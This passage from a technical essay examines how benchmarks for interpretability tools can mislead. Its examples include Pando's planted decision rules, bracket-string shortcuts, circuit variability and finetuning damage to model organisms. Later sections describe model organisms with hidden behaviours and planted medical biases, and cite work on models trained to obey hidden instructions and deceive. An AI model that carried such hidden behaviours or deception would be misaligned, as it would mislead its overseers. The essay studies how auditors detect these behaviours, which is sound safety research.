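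General ability correlated with rule recovery because simple rules are easier to recover and damage the model less when installed. Among rules of the same depth, the accuracy of the best one-field rule correlated with each agent's accuracy (rank correlation 0.46 to 0.78) and with both measures of general ability (about 0.35). When Wang and colleagues controlled for the best one-field rule's accuracy, none of the correlations between general ability and rule recovery remained significant. This problem does not affect their logit lens result, which compares two models trained on the same rule.

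Installing deeper rules also damages the model more. On a test of chat quality, the released depth-1 models scored 89.6% as high as the original Gemma, and the depth-4 models scored 79.6% as high. A tool may therefore do worse at depth 4 because the rule is deeper, because the model is more damaged, or both.

Complex rules also make single runs unreliable. Wang and colleagues ran the RelP agent five times on one model of depth 1 and one of depth 3. The agent found the simple rule every time, but for the complex one it gave a structurally different rule on almost every run, with accuracies from 47% to 87%. They therefore run each agent five times, drop the best and worst results, and average the rest. Test builders can also reject trees in which some field makes no difference, and report results by effective complexity as well as depth. The one-field measure is approximate, because two rules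 can be equally predictable from one field and still differ in how complicated the rest is.

### What label balance does to a score

The example rule that requires low oversight, logging off and a risk estimate above 70 would say yes to only about 7% of *Pando*'s records, so an agent that always answers no would be right 93% of the time without knowing anything about the rule. The table shows how balance affects what a test can measure:

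| Balance of answers | Accuracy of always giving the common answer | Most information in ten answers | Chance that ten random records all have the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50% | 10 bits | 0.2% |
| 60/40 | 60% | 9.7 bits | 0.6% |
| 90/10 | 90% | 4.7 bits | 35% |

The average information in one answer is its entropy, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the share of yes answers. At 90/10, ten answers carry less than half as much information as at 50/50, and an agent that sees only those ten has about a one in three chance of never seeing the rarer answer. Accuracy gains are also easy to misread, because an increase from 90% to 92% removes a fifth of the errors, as does an increase from 50% to 60%. Averaging the accuracy on yes records and the accuracy on no records makes scores easier to interpret, because always giving the common answer then scores 50% at any balance.

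Zhong and colleagues' limits of 40% and 60% avoid most of these problems. An agent that always gives whichever answer was more common among the ten it has seen scores about 48%. This is below half probably because drawing more of one answer leaves fewer remaining records with that answer.

But the limits also exclude some of the most natural rules. If two independent fields each split the records in half, "A and B" is true a quarter of the time and "A or B" three quarters of the time. All eight rules of this type fail the balance requirement, so only one-field rules and XOR are left. A builder who wants both realistic rules and balanced answers can use uneven thresholds chosen to fit the rule. For example, if two independent conditions each hold for 71% of records, both hold for about 50%.

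### How balancing the labels can teach the wrong rule

Resampling is another way to balance the labels, and it can change what the network learns. For example, a string of ten brackets of one type is valid if the brackets match correctly. Only 42 of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible strings are valid, so a network that rejects every string would score 96%. The builder therefore makes half of the examples valid and draws the other half at random from the 982 invalid strings.

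Now consider a network that only checks whether the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones. It accepts all valid strings. Of the 1,024 strings, 252 have equal counts, so it wrongly accepts 252 − 42 = 210 of the 982 invalid ones. Its accuracy on the balanced data is

½ · 1 + ½ · (1 − 210/982) ≈ 89%.

On the original data, the same shortcut scores about 79%, which is worse than rejecting everything. Balancing the labels made it a much better strategy by comparison. Longer strings raise its score further, because random strings are less likely to have equal counts. At 40 brackets, the counting rule scores about 94%.

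The obvious repair is to use only invalid strings with equal counts. Counting is then no better than chance, but another shortcut does very well. A valid string has to start with an opening bracket and end with a closing one, and only 28 of the 210 strings do both. One of them is)(()()(). The table gives the accuracy of each rule when half of the examples are valid:

| Rule the network might learn | Random invalid strings | The 210 with equal counts | The 28 that also start and end correctly |
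|---|---|---|---|
| Counts are equal | 89% | 50% | 50% |
| First and last brackets are right | 89% | 93% | 50% |
| Both of these | 99% | 93% | 50% |
| Proper nesting | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Training on only the hardest strings would not determine how the network responds to ordinary invalid strings, so a builder should train on a mix of all three types. The builder should also report the score on each type separately, because a network can have a high average score and still fail completely on the small group of strings that distinguishes nesting from the shortcuts.

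Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) give a general method for making hard negatives in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*. They warn that random negatives often differ so much from positives that a network can classify them without learning the underlying algorithm. They therefore make half of their negatives by inserting, replacing or deleting random symbols in a positive string, usually very few. This works for many languages without special design, but less well for brackets of one type. Any single edit that changes a valid string makes the numbers of opening and closing brackets unequal, so the counting rule correctly rejects the result. Swapping an opening and a closing bracket is a better source of negatives here because it keeps the counts equal.

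### Two rules that fit all the training data

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) deliberately used training data that fit two different rules. They trained 270 small transformers on a million bracket strings each. Half of the strings were properly nested, and the other half had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so checking the counts gave the same answer as checking the nesting. All the transformers reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of these two types.

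They then tested the networks on 1,000 strings with equal counts but wrong nesting. Many networks either accepted nearly all of these strings or rejected most of them. A small third group classified them by the first bracket alone, but cannot have done so for ordinary strings, where that rule would misclassify half of the negatives. Networks with one layer never learned nesting. Those with two or three layers could learn either the nesting rule or the equal-count rule, depending on the training settings and the random seed. *Patterning* (2026) uses the same ambiguous data for the same reason, that only the excluded strings show which algorithm a network learned.

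If the answer key lists "nesting" for one of the counting networks, a tool that correctly reports counting gets no credit. Neither balanced labels nor 99% validation accuracy would reveal the error in the key.

An interpretability tool can sometimes detect which rule a network learned. Using only ordinary strings, Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that distinguish positions where more brackets have closed than opened. Networks with such heads usually followed the nesting rule, but removing the heads showed that some had been working against it. The heads were a useful sign of the rule, but they were not the part of the network that carried it out.

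### Cases missing from training

The bracket networks went wrong because their training data contained no cases where the two rules differ. Builders can check for such gaps by holding out a whole class of cases. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), for example, tests bracket networks separately on arrangements absent from training and on nesting deeper than two levels, the maximum in training. Separate tests are useful because a network might handle new arrangements at familiar depths but fail at greater ones.

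Training coverage is good in *Pando*, because it has 100,000 records and at most 16 leaves, so each leaf appears thousands of times. *Pando* also requires 95% accuracy on validation records, which is just strict enough to detect a leaf the model hasn't learned. At depth 4, a leaf covers about 6% of the records, so a model that gets one completely wrong cannot reach 95%. At depth 5, a leaf would cover only about 3%, and a model with the same failure could pass. Deeper trees would need a stricter threshold or a separate check for each leaf.

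### Cases the tool never sees

Good training coverage ensures that the network knows the rule, but the agent still sees only a few records. If the leaves are equally common, the expected number of leaves that k random records miss is

2^d · (1 − 1/2^d)^k.

| Depth | Leaves | Missed by 3 records | Missed by 10 | Missed by 50 | Expected accuracy with 10 records, fields and thresholds known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
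| 1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 97% |
| 3 | 8 | 5.4 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 87% |
| 4 | 16 | 13.2 | 8.4 | 0.6 | 74% |

The last column shows how an agent would score if it knew everything about the tree except the answers at its leaves, and guessed at the leaves it hadn't seen. It could do slightly better by using the balance of the answers. At depth 4, even this agent would score only about 74%, because more than half of the leaves are unseen. RelP's 61% looks less poor compared with 74% than with 100%.

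Seeing all 16 leaves of a tree takes 54 random queries on average, while an agent that already knew the tree's structure could do it with 16 chosen ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest letting agents choose their queries in future versions, because random queries often miss informative branches of deep trees.

They also repeated their tests with 3, 5, 20 and 50 records instead of 10. The ranking of the methods hardly changed, but the gaps between them did. With three records, RelP led the examples-only agent by about 10 points when explanations were absent or unfaithful. With ten, it led by 4.7 and 3.7 points respectively, and the lead shrank further with more records. A benchmark with three records would therefore have made the same tool look more than twice as useful, so a reported gain in points means little without the number of records.

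More records help only if the agent uses them to test its rule. In one example from the automated search for better agents, the true rule used colour, horsepower and drivetrain. GPT-5.1 left out horsepower and concluded that the model output "yes" for white cars with front-wheel drive. Its prompt included advice to start with one or two fields and add more only if needed. The shorter rule fitted most of the ten examples and was right on 75% of the new records.

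### Circuits that vary with the sample of inputs

Circuit tools also work from a sample of inputs, and a different sample can give a different circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examines whether a different circuit means that the network uses a different mechanism. In its copying task, the input contains five random words, a target word and ten distracting words, then repeats the first five words, and the network should continue with the target. The words have no meaningful connection, so the researchers could vary how common they were in the network's training data without changing the task.

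They ran ACDC on five language models with up to 1.4 billion weights. For each model, they used four groups of words, ranging from rare to common, plus a mixture. They drew three separate samples for each of these five sets, which produced 75 circuits in total. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of shared connections by the number that appear in at least one of the two.

Circuits from different frequency groups overlapped only 0.01 to 0.03 less than circuits from the same group. Overlap within the same group averaged 0.39 in the largest model and 0.80 in the smallest, so most of the variation came from drawing a new sample or running the tool again rather than from word frequency.

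The researchers then tested whether the differences between the circuits mattered. They started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. These additions improved accuracy on the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as on the condition they came from. In the four larger models, connections found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover at least 99% of the accuracy that the full circuits gained over the connections common to all five. Replacing activations with those from another frequency group had almost the same effect as replacing them with those from the same group. These results suggest that the circuits performed the same computation despite their different connections.

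A negative result like this is convincing only if the tests could have detected a real difference. The researchers therefore built a synthetic task with two rules. After one cue, a small transformer had to copy a word from the prompt, and after another, it had to ignore the prompt and use a memorised pairing. They first confirmed by ablation that, in six trained networks, the two rules depended on different groups of components. Their tests then detected differences in both the circuits and what the circuits did. The study still leaves open whether rare and common words involve different features within the same component.

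*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) disputes that different circuits are generally interchangeable. Mahale studied how GPT-2 small picks out the right person's name, and varied seven choices in the analysis rather than only the inputs. These included the discovery method, the ablation and the measure of success. Two typical circuits shared only 4% of their connections. They agreed on which examples they got right barely more than chance would predict, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

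The two results are compatible, because a single method may find versions of the same mechanism in different samples even if different methods find different mechanisms. Kappa also makes accurate circuits appear to disagree more than they do. At the sizes where Mahale's circuits were about 95% accurate, they agreed on up to 92% of examples, and kappa was low only because their rare errors fell on different examples.

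Mahale also turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the network the behaviour occurs and how widely it is spread. Two analyses chosen at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time, and 73.1% of the time when both used the same sample of prompts, so the sample was not the main source of disagreement. Measuring how often a new sample alone would change the statement would require comparing analyses that differ only in their prompts.

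A description of a circuit that is exact for one kind of input may not hold for another. Li and colleagues found that removing a head had only weakly related effects on ordinary bracket strings and on the strings they had held out. Anyone using a network to test circuit tools should therefore state which inputs the answer key covers.

The table lists the main choices that can mislead a tester, with a check for each.

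| Choice | Possible false conclusion | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A rule so simple that ten examples reveal it | The tool adds nothing | See how much room the examples-only score leaves |
| A rule so complex that every agent is near chance | The tool finds nothing | Score the named fields separately and compare with nearest neighbour |
| Tree depth as the measure of complexity | The tool can handle three-field rules | Compute the best one-field accuracy and reject trees with fields that make no difference |
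| One run per model | One tool is better than another on a hard rule | Repeat each run and report the spread |
| Answers split 90/10 | An accuracy of 90% shows that the agent found the rule | Compare with always giving the common answer |
| Balanced labels with random negatives | The network learned the planted rule | Test on inputs where the rule and likely shortcuts disagree |
| Training data that omit a class of cases | The network follows the rule on every input | Hold out whole classes of cases and score each leaf separately |
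| A single number of random queries | The tool is worth a fixed number of points | Repeat with several numbers of queries and count the unseen leaves |
| One circuit from each kind of input | Different inputs use different mechanisms | Extract several circuits from each kind and run every circuit on the other inputs |

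## Whether results carry over to ordinary models

Even a test that avoids all of these mistakes shows only how a tool performs in an artificial setting, and most people want to use it on ordinary models. The usual defence is that artificial tests are easy. Zhong and colleagues argue that if tools struggle in a setting as favourable as *Pando*, they are unlikely to solve the harder problem of auditing real models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a lower-bound test for a similar reason. Its features are directions by construction, which is what SAEs are designed to find, so they think an SAE that fails the test is unlikely to do well on language models.

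The argument assumes that the test is at least as easy as the real task in every respect that affects the tool's performance. If the test is easier in most respects but harder in one, a tool may fail the test because of that one and still work on an ordinary model.

### Where the artificial setting may be harder

SynthSAEBench is harder than a large language model in at least one respect, because its features are more crowded. Each feature overlaps with its closest neighbour by about 0.15 on average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that in a space of 6,000 dimensions, even ten trillion random features would keep this overlap below 0.1. Some of the SAEs' errors could therefore come from crowding that would not occur in a large model.

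Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs and their training, not the assumption that features are directions. Their experiment shows that SAEs have trouble even when the assumption holds, but it can't show that the assumption holds in language models. There, the SAEs and their training may fall short and the assumption may also be false.

*Pando* may be harder than some real audits for tools that use a ready-made dictionary, because its SAEs were trained before the finetuning and may lack an entry for the planted rule. An auditor avoids this problem by training an SAE on the model under investigation, or by studying something the model learned before its SAE was trained. The negative result for SAEs is therefore not a lower bound. This objection does not apply to gradient methods, which use no dictionary.

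### What finetuning did to Pando's models

Finetuning can also damage a model in ways that have nothing to do with the planted behaviour. Wang and colleagues propose three criteria for a good model organism:

1. It shows the planted behaviour when it should, and not otherwise.
2. It keeps the general abilities of the model it came from, such as factual knowledge and chat quality.
3. Its written reasoning and its activations look natural, meaning that they resemble the original model's on unrelated prompts.

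All eleven earlier projects they reviewed had measured the planted behaviour, but none had fully measured general chat ability.

Wang and colleagues score reasoning by having the original model and the one with the planted behaviour solve school maths problems. A language model acting as judge sees a few examples from each and then guesses which of the two wrote a given solution. If the judge is right a fraction d of the time, the score is 2(1 − d), capped at 1, so a model that it can't tell from the original scores 1. They score activations by averaging the difference between the two models' activations on unrelated web text, translating that average into words, and calculating the share of words that have nothing to do with the planted behaviour.

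They applied these measures to 80 of *Pando*'s car-buying models, all without explanations, and trained a replacement for each on the same rule. Zhong and colleagues had trained the originals with supervised finetuning (SFT), which makes the target answer more likely. Wang and colleagues trained the replacements with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in a pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Each replacement had to reach the same 95% accuracy as the original. The default settings achieved this for all 20 rules of depth 1 but only 7 of the 20 at depth 4, so the team adjusted the settings for the rest.

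The table gives average scores as a percentage of the score of Gemma 2 before finetuning:

| Measure | Released models (SFT) | Replacements (DPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 96.6 | 97.8 |
| Chat quality | 85.7 | 94.1 |
| Naturalness of reasoning | 46.7 | 88.0 |

The judge recognised the released models' reasoning 77% of the time and the replacements' only 55% of the time. Activations looked about 99% natural in both groups.

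Wang and colleagues then ran nine of *Pando*'s agents on both versions of each model. They checked whether changes in the scores for ability and naturalness predicted changes in how accurately each agent recovered the rule. For the logit lens, the scores together explained 25% of the variance beyond what tree depth explained. The logit lens improved most on models that had regained the most knowledge and chat quality. The agent that was given only the ten examples showed no such link, so the examples can't account for the link.

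One depth-3 model, for example, has a rule that uses brand, number of seats and price. When the model rejected a BMW, the logit lens ranked "BMW" about 23rd on average among the likely words in the original version and about eighth in the retrained version. With the original version, the agent reported a rule about price alone in four of five runs, with 56% accuracy. With the retrained version, it included the brand in four of five runs, with 74–77% accuracy.

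The link is weaker than this example suggests. No score was a significant predictor by itself after correction for multiple tests. The circuit tracer also showed a significant link, but it disappeared when Wang and colleagues left out any one of certain models. A tool can also improve on some models and get worse on others with no average gain, so the regression does not overturn *Pando*'s negative result for the logit lens. The regression does make it plausible that damage to the models explains part of that result.

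### Two more suites

Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 19 models from Szablewski and colleagues. Each is a version of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, with one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts. Logit lens readings were again clearer in models with more knowledge (rank correlation 0.76), better chat quality (0.61) and more natural reasoning (0.58).

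But DPO models did better than SFT models with the same quirk on knowledge, chat quality and logit lens readings. With nine DPO models and ten SFT models, we can't separate the effect of ability from that of the training method. The logit lens readings were also faint. Even the clearest reading among the submarine models put less than 0.1% of the probability on words related to the quirk. Results from activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, had no significant link with any of the scores.

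The third suite is closer to a real audit. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to have one of three biases when answering medical questions: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. Of 603 trained versions, 163 met the thresholds for showing the bias often in the targeted group and rarely in other patients.

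They examined these with the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that corrects for how later layers transform the activations. The table shows the rank correlation between two abilities and the share of words in the lens's output that related to the bias:

| Bias | Models | Chat quality | Medical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 61 | +0.29 | +0.49 |
| Gender | 59 | −0.40 | +0.01 |
| Age | 43 | −0.49 | −0.33 |

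Better chat quality was associated with clearer readings for the race bias and less clear readings for the other two. A tester therefore can't assume that a damaged model makes a test harder or easier. Wang and colleagues say that these scores predict how much a tool will reveal, but the direction of the relationship depends on the bias, so the scores are of little use for a new behaviour.

The link with successful audits is weaker still. An auditing agent questioned each model, either without an interpretability tool or with one of three, and described any bias it found. Wang and colleagues calculated 60 correlations between the models' scores and the agent's success, and only one remained significant after correction. Even that one may overstate the evidence, because many of the models are closely related: 58 of the 163 are blends of the original Llama and other models in the study.

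How often a model mentioned the bias in its own reasoning was a much better predictor of the agent's success, with a correlation of 0.79 when the agent had no tool. The models with the race bias mentioned it in 79% of their biased answers, compared with 44% for gender and 9% for age, and the agent's success rates followed the same order. An audit can therefore succeed because the model explains itself, which is the problem *Pando* was designed to avoid.

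The blends come from a method that Wang and colleagues recommend for making model organisms more natural. It averages the finetuned weights with the original ones:

W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_finetuned.

In one model with the age bias, lowering q from 1 to 0.8 did not noticeably weaken the bias, and the other scores moved closer to the original's. Blends of DPO models had the best overall score for each bias. But a model that resembles the original Llama may not resemble one that picked up the bias through ordinary training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria are only proxies for realism and that they have not shown these qualities affect what the tools find.

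### Why success proves less than failure

A success carries over only if the test is at least as hard as the real task in every respect that affects the tool's performance. People who build these tests rarely claim this, because they simplify on purpose. A tool can also succeed by detecting something that only the artificial model has.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 model organisms, including models with false beliefs, models trained on bad advice and one trained to love cats. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts, averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens, and could identify the topic of the finetuning from these averages. When they added one of these averages to the activations of a model trained on risky financial advice and asked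 it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

An agent with this information and five queries identified the general aim of the finetuning for 91% of the models. The best agent without it managed 39% with 50 queries. Chat training on a broad range of data, by contrast, left little or no trace. A tool that scores 91% on these model organisms could therefore find almost nothing in an ordinary model.

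Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. All the finetuning texts share a topic, so a model can predict them better by keeping that topic active all the time. To test this, they reset the activations along the direction of the trace to their original values. Predictions of the finetuning texts got worse in all three models they tried, and predictions of ordinary text improved in two of them.

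Some model organisms reveal their training in their responses, so it can be detected without access to their activations. In *your model organisms might be fried* (2026), Daniel Tan, J Bostock and colleagues examined 18,584 responses from *AuditBench* models that had learned their hidden behaviour from invented documents. They found that 15.2% mentioned the fictional AI model or laboratory in those documents. In a sample of these responses, 41% did so without a reason in the prompt, and about half of those also described the hidden behaviour as if it were a documented fact. Extrapolated to the full set, this last group makes up about 3% of all responses.

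One of *AuditBench*'s developers replied that its main results came from different models, based on Llama. Another commenter thought "fried" was too strong but agreed that the planted behaviours were too conspicuous for a demanding audit. A separate team reported in the comments that it could detect 73% of *AuditBench*'s hidden behaviours by collecting text to which the organism assigns a much higher probability than a reference model does. This method may work only because the organisms leak their training data.

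A tool can also appear to succeed because it removes the behaviour it was supposed to reveal. Basani, Tan and Li, in *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, studied models trained to obey hidden instructions. They warn that finetuning such a model to report honestly on itself may erase the deception. An honest answer would then not show whether the method works on a model that still deceives. Testing for the deception again after finetuning would expose the problem.

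### Adding unrelated data

Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the finetuning data. In their experiments, adding even one unrelated text for every ten finetuning texts greatly reduced the trace. When there were equal numbers of each, none of their agents could reliably identify the topic. In one of the three models, however, mixing also clearly weakened the false beliefs they had planted, which partly explains why the behaviour was harder to find.

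Szablewski and colleagues controlled for this by adjusting the training until all models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Mixing in equal amounts of unrelated data then had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and stayed about the same in four.

Wang and colleagues also found that adding chat data made the medical models' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, because the models picked up the style of the added conversations. With one dataset, 11.1% of the medical models' solutions to maths problems contained bullet points, compared with 1.5% for the original Llama. These models' activations already looked almost entirely natural, so the chat data had nothing to repair. Wang and colleagues therefore advise against adding chat data by default.

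Zhong and colleagues tried mixing in general text to make the test fairer to SAEs, but this seems to have made *Pando*'s models worse too. In the few models that Wang and colleagues checked, chat quality was 37–38% below the original Gemma's with web text and 19–23% below it with instruction data. Without mixing, the average loss was 14%. Mixing may therefore have made the test less fair to the logit lens.

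How the builder installs the behaviour has a more consistent effect than mixing. Szablewski and colleagues rewrote or added to part of OLMo 2's preference training data to teach the quirk, which is closer to how a quirk might arise in practice. Activation oracles identified the quirk in these and similar Gemma models 10.8% of the time, compared with 41.1% for all directly trained models. The researchers also trained new models on the answers of existing organisms, and the oracles' accuracy on these averaged 16.3%. The quirks were about equally strong, so the usual organisms seem to make activation oracles look better than they are.

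Whether one organism is a harder test than another depends on the tool. Activation oracles did poorly on the organisms with rewritten preference data, but Wang and colleagues' logit lens gave its clearest readings on DPO models, including those organisms.

### Whether tools rank in the same order

The most direct evidence would come from comparing how the same tools rank on synthetic and ordinary models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso come closest to this for SAEs. On both SynthSAEBench and language models, Matryoshka SAEs pick out concepts well but reconstruct poorly, while Matching Pursuit SAEs show the opposite pattern. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs perform nearly the same as each other on both. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that performance on their benchmark carries over to language models.

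The agreement is encouraging, but they report no rank correlation, and the language-model patterns were already known when they built the benchmark. A stronger test would rank new types of SAE on synthetic data and then on language models. The rankings are also uncertain. Korznikov and colleagues found Matryoshka the worst of four types on SynthSAEBench, and Chanin has since advised against two metrics commonly used to compare SAEs on language models.

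*MIB* tests circuit-finding tools on both models with known circuits and ordinary models, but it scores results on the ordinary models by faithfulness. A difference between the two rankings could therefore come from the score rather than the kind of model.

Nobody appears to have ranked *Pando*'s full set of tools on decisions that a model learned through ordinary training. Karvonen and colleagues' test comes closest, but it left out gradient methods, so we don't know whether the tools that did best in *Pando* would also do best on ordinary models. A comparison could use their approach of editing a prompt and checking whether the model's behaviour changes, which provides a correct answer without a planted rule.
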